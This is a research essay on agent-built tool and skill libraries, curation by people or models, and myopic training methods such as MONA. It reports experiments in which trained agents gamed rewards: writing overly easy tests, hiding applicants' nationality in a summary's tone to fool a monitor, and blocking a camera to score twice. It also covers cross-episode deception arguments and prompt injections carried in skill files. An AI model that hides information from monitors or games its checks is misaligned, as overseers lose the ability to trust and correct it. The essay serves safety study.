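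### A minimal protocol

A convincing test of an agent-made library needs at least these steps:

1. **Choose the tasks before building the library.** The tasks should recur about as often as they do in real use, with some that never recur. The agent builds its library on the earlier tasks, and the researchers then freeze it and test it on later ones.
2. **Run three versions with the same model and total budget.** One has the full library. Another can write tools but starts every task with none, which removes sharing and little else. The last has no tool-making system and spends the money on extra attempts. If training shaped the agent, the researchers should also train one without a library.
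3. **Count every cost.** This includes failed tools, testing, maintenance and retrieval, with building costs listed separately. The researchers can then calculate how many later tasks the library needs to break even.
4. **Record where each tool came from.** Only a use on a different task counts as reuse, with exact copies and adapted ones reported separately. As Li recommends, the size of the library and its performance should appear as they change over time, not only at the end.
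5. **Remove the tools that seem to matter.** Near-duplicates should come out together, and the researchers should rerun the tasks that used them.
6. **Build the library several times.** Repeated test runs of one library show how much the agent's luck varies, but not whether the method would produce a good library again.

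## Can people keep the tool library so that the agent can stay myopic?

Cross-task credit gives an agent a reason to make good tools, but it also gives the agent a stake in what happens after its current task, which some safety researchers would rather avoid. If people or a separate process decide what goes into the library, the agent might benefit from stored tools while training still scores it on one task at a time.

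### The safety case for myopia

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards any plan that scores well, whether or not people understand it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. Such moves are harmless in Go because the rules define winning exactly. Users' requests are vaguer, so when an agent does something baffling, people may not be able to tell whether it has found a better method or a flaw in the reward. A short horizon removes many of these cases, because the agent gets no reward for a plan whose benefits come only after the horizon.

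A more serious worry is deception. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) argues that an agent that cares about reward across episodes might behave well in training only so that developers deploy it, and then pursue its own goals. An agent that cares only about the current episode has no reason to do this.

*Open Problems with Myopia*, which Hubinger coauthored, illustrates the issue with a button that gives the agent 1 point now but takes away 10 points in the next episode. A myopic agent presses it. An agent that doesn't press it is giving up reward now for more reward later, as a deceptive agent does.

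An agent that spends effort on a tool for later tasks makes the same kind of trade. Training that rewards this might therefore also make an agent more willing to deceive, though this is only a guess about how the training would generalise. The SAGE, SkillRise and SkillOS tests measured performance, not willingness to deceive.

Even a myopic agent, which cares only about the present episode, might decline to press a button that gives it 1 point now but takes 10 points from the next episode. In an example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, the agent assumes that its earlier copies reason exactly as it does. If it presses the button, the previous copy presumably did too, so it ends up with 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it doesn't press the button, it gets 0.

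### What a self-written library adds to the risk

When an agent writes its own library, the library carries information from one task to the next. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists persistent memory and shared context among the ways an ambitious goal could spread between copies of an AI. A skill file is both, and later agents read it as instructions.

The library also makes the button argument more plausible. An agent that finds a well-stocked library has evidence that earlier copies worked for their successors, and might conclude it should do the same. If people write the library, its contents aren't evidence of how earlier copies behaved.

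Hubinger expects a one-episode horizon to be hard to enforce. A one-step horizon is easier to enforce, because any planning over several steps is a warning sign. An agent with a one-task horizon has to plan over many steps, so an inspector would have to work out whether its plans stop at the end of the task. Controlling the library avoids part of this problem, because people can read everything that passes through it from one task to the next, even if they can't read the agent's plans.

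### Three ways to divide the work

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed getting broad abilities from many AI services instead of a single far-sighted agent. One of these services develops new ones. LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's slides on *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) contrast services, which people judge by how well they do their task, with agents that pursue one overall goal.

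In a tool library organised this way, writing a login function is a separate task with its own specification and test. The agent that counts a user's songs only calls the function.

The work of keeping the library can fall to people in several ways:

| Arrangement | Who supplies the foresight | The agent's incentive | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write the tools | The people who write them | To use a tool if it helps with the current task | Tools based on what only the agent has found out |
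| The agent proposes tools and people accept them | Whoever asks for proposals, and the reviewers | None to propose anything | Any improvement in proposals through training |
| Training rewards a reviewer's forecast of a tool's usefulness | The reviewer | To write tools the reviewer expects to be useful | Tools whose value the reviewer can't foresee |

The agent has the least influence over later tasks when people write all the tools. But an agent that has just taken twenty steps to discover how an app splits its lists into pages may have information that the tool's author lacks. Richard Ngo makes a related objection to Drexler's model in *Comments on CAIS*, arguing that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into separate parts. He also doubts that agents trained in open-ended environments would stay bounded just because people used them as services.

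Letting the agent propose tools keeps more of that knowledge. To avoid giving the agent an incentive to propose tools, developers should ask for proposals after scoring the task and leave the reviewers' decision out of the reward. If the agent wrote proposals during the task, it could use up turns it needs for the task, and per-task scoring would discourage it from writing them.

The incentive can also return indirectly. If developers later train the model to imitate its accepted proposals, acceptance in effect becomes a reward. If they choose between versions of an agent by how many of each version's tools people accept, they would create the kind of hidden incentive that Krueger and colleagues found with outer loops.

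### How useful are the skills that people supply?

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) compared agents with and without skills on 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and office work. Each task came with skills written independently of the benchmark, and fixed tests determined whether the agent passed. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

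Skills helped most when they contained specialist knowledge that the models didn't apply on their own. In one task, the agent has to use river flow records to find stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents tried simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that gave the US Geological Survey's standard distribution and the commands to fit it, they passed 68.5% of the time. The average gain was 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering, where the models already know more.

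Li and colleagues also tested skills that agents wrote. One agent read the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills. The table gives pass rates in per cent.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Supplied skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
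| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, but the skills may not have caused all of the drop. In ten of twelve audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never looked at them, and unread skills shouldn't make an agent do worse than having none. Missing runs could account for about one point of the drop for Claude Code and Codex, and three for Gemini CLI. In at least one Claude Code run, the agent used up its attempt writing the skill and never produced an answer.

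One of the clearest examples of a bad skill is also doubtful. The agent wrote itself a skill with an instruction to convert measurements from millimetres, which put its result off by a factor of 1,000 from the answer the test expected. Ten days later, the maintainers changed the test to accept that reading of the units as well.

According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, self-written skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points on average in an earlier version of the benchmark. The two versions were tested with different models, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that the tasks have changed too much for direct comparison. But self-written skills brought no average benefit in either version.

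This is good evidence for supplying skills but a poor test of agent-made libraries, because the agents wrote their skills before solving any tasks and had no experience to record. On SkillFlow-Bench, where agents write skills after attempting related tasks, several models improved.

The comparison also isn't strictly between human and AI authors, because the maintainers checked that people had written the task instructions but didn't check who had written the skills. They chose skills from the top quarter by quality. These average 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills, so most teams' libraries will probably be worse than this one.

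### MONA rewards the forecast

Farquhar and colleagues' MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is the formal version of rewarding a reviewer's forecast. It replaces the later rewards in the return with an overseer's approval, so in situation $s_i$ the agent learns to choose the action $a$ with the highest total of immediate reward and approval:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big(r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)\big)$$

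Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

The login function from the break-even example takes 2,000 tokens to write and saves a net 30 tokens per task, on average, if one task in ten needs a login. Suppose the agent proposes it as a separate step after finishing a task, and the reviewer expects 1,000 more tasks, a tenth of them with logins. If the reward counts tokens, $r^I$ is −2,000 and $r^A$ is 30,000. The total is 28,000, so training encourages the agent to write functions like this one.

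If the reviewer expects only one task in 25 to need a login, the forecast saving is zero and the total is −2,000, which discourages writing the function. The reward is the same however often later tasks use the function, whereas SAGE's bonus for making a skill depends on actual later use.

### What MONA's experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether the second step's reward also counted toward the first step.

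In one setting, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model judged whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, for example by giving them all the same answer. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less reward in training and wrote better code. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that it had room to improve, which makes the setting less realistic.)

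The second setting is more like a skill library, because the agent writes a text that it later relies on. The agent summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

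With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The monitor checked the whole summary but didn't detect this. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

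A reviewer could miss a message hidden in a skill file in the same way. Reviewing everything that goes into the library is therefore a weaker safeguard on its own than when combined with removing the agent's reason to hide anything.

In the third setting, a simple grid world, the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. Agents with a longer horizon learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't. Adding errors to the overseer's approval made good performance harder to reach with a very short horizon. But even with large errors, some horizon length still gave good results without cheating.

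### When the reviewer can't predict usefulness

The agent can learn only from what the reviewer foresees. If the reviewer underestimates how many later tasks will need a tool, training discourages the agent from making a tool that would have been worth the effort. Overestimating encourages tools that are never worth the effort, and the reward stays the same however little they are used later.

A skill's usefulness is partly predictable. In Piao and colleagues' tests, the language model could usually pick the better of two finished skills by reading them. But even careful people can misjudge which skills will help. Li and colleagues' reviewers ran agents with and without the skills before accepting a task, yet in the final results the supplied skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some of those skills prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked.

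Having an agent try the new tool on sample tasks can improve a forecast, but under MONA, putting the result into the reward would bring back the problem that the method is meant to prevent. In a similar experiment with the loans, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision from the agent's summary, and they based the agent's approval on how that decision turned out. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in its summary.

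Reviewers could still use such trials to decide which tools to keep, as long as the results don't affect the agent's reward. This would protect the library from bad tools, but the agent would go on proposing them.

Farquhar and colleagues rank the safety of several ways to approve an agent's actions. In one of the safest, the overseer judges whether the action would help them finish the job themselves. That would be too strict for many agent tools. For example, a person might see no use for the script mentioned earlier that combined a user's images into one. The researchers expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the work.

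Under MONA, the agent also has a reason to mislead the reviewer within a single step. It could write an impressive description for a mediocre function, or add parameters that make the function look more general than it is. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this problem with the example of a novel that contains propaganda for AI. A supervisor can't judge the novel's effects without reading it, but may be persuaded by it in the process. If the supervisor rejects anything unclear, the agent is limited to actions whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain, and the benefits of a reusable tool are rarely immediate.

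Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future agents whose plans people can't follow. They don't recommend it for current systems, and in 2025 they thought better monitoring was enough for the time being. For tool making today, the loss of tools may outweigh the gain in safety.

### The work of reviewing skills

People can't review every skill that exists. Li and colleagues counted about 2 million public skills in spring 2026, up from 37,000 in January, although some appear in more than one source. For their benchmark, they accepted 87 of 400 candidate tasks from 142 contributors. A maintainer spent at least 30 minutes on each submission that passed the automatic checks. At that rate, reviewing 2 million skills would take a million hours, or about a year of work for 500 people.

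No single team needs all of them. A company with 100 shared functions could review them in about 50 hours, plus more time whenever the functions change. But at $60 an hour for a reviewer, a half-hour review adds $30 to the cost $K$ of making a tool. The saved skill for filing change requests, described earlier, cut the cost of each use by $0.17, so it would need about 177 uses to pay for the review alone. A routine office job may reach that many uses, but many smaller tools would not.

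Most public skills are short. About 60% consist of a single file, and the typical instructions are about 1,200 tokens long, so a person can read one in a few minutes. Checking it takes longer, because the reviewer has to know whether the flood formula is right or what a script does with the user's files.

Shared registries also let strangers write instructions for the agent. According to Li's survey of skill libraries, ClawSafety, a study of personal agents with broad access to their users' accounts and files, found that skill files can carry prompt injections, hidden instructions that make an agent act against its user. The danger is greater than with an ordinary web page because agents tend to trust their skills. Stopping the agent from writing to the library therefore gains little if the library accepts unchecked files from anyone else. Li considers it basic to running a library to record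 where each skill came from and to be able to undo changes.

Reviewers also face people who try to get around the rules. The SkillsBench maintainers have a policy of closing submissions that contain grammar mistakes meant to fool detectors of AI-written text.

Even a well-reviewed library is useful only if the agent picks the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks. Performance fell substantially when agents had to choose which of the supplied skills to load, and when those skills were mixed with others. Someone therefore has to organise the library as well as check it.

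### Handing the library to another model

A separate trained curator, like the one in SkillOS, could take over much of this work. The agent that carries out the tasks would stay myopic, but the curator would have a long horizon because its reward depends on tasks that come after its edits.

Commenters made much the same objection to Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that if a system's plans achieve chosen effects far in the future, some part of the system must have reasoned about those effects. Dividing the system into short-sighted parts doesn't remove that reasoning.

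Hubinger replied that a model can reason about the distant future and still be myopic in the relevant sense, if its goal concerns only its own next output. For instance, it might aim to write exactly what some trusted process would write. Another commenter pointed out that a model that imitates a deceptive process will be deceptive too. Hubinger agreed and said developers should choose a process that isn't deceptive. By the same reasoning, a myopic agent that follows its library is only as trustworthy as whoever writes the library.

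The loan experiment with the frozen decision-maker is a reason to worry about trained curators. The experiment rewarded one model for writing text that led a second, frozen model to a good result, and the first model learned to slip forbidden information into the text. SkillOS trains its curator in the same way, so if the tests for later tasks had a loophole, the curator could earn reward by writing skills that exploit it.

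Moving the long horizon from the agent to a curator still has some advantages. A curator only edits a library, so it can send a message or spend a user's money only through an agent that follows what it writes. People can inspect its edits before any agent reads them, and can undo them. People have fewer chances to step in when the same agent acts for users and plans for later tasks.

Some upkeep needs no long horizon. Stitch refactors programs after the tasks are solved, based only on repetition in those programs. Xing and colleagues choose between skill rewrites with a simple statistical model, which can't plan ahead either. Neither method would write a tool for a need that hasn't come up yet, so the system needs a person or model that looks ahead to do that.

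Nobody appears to have tested whether a library kept by people makes an agent more myopic. MONA's experiments had no skill library, SkillsBench trained no agents, and the SkillOS experiments measured how many tasks the agent solved, not how far ahead it planned.
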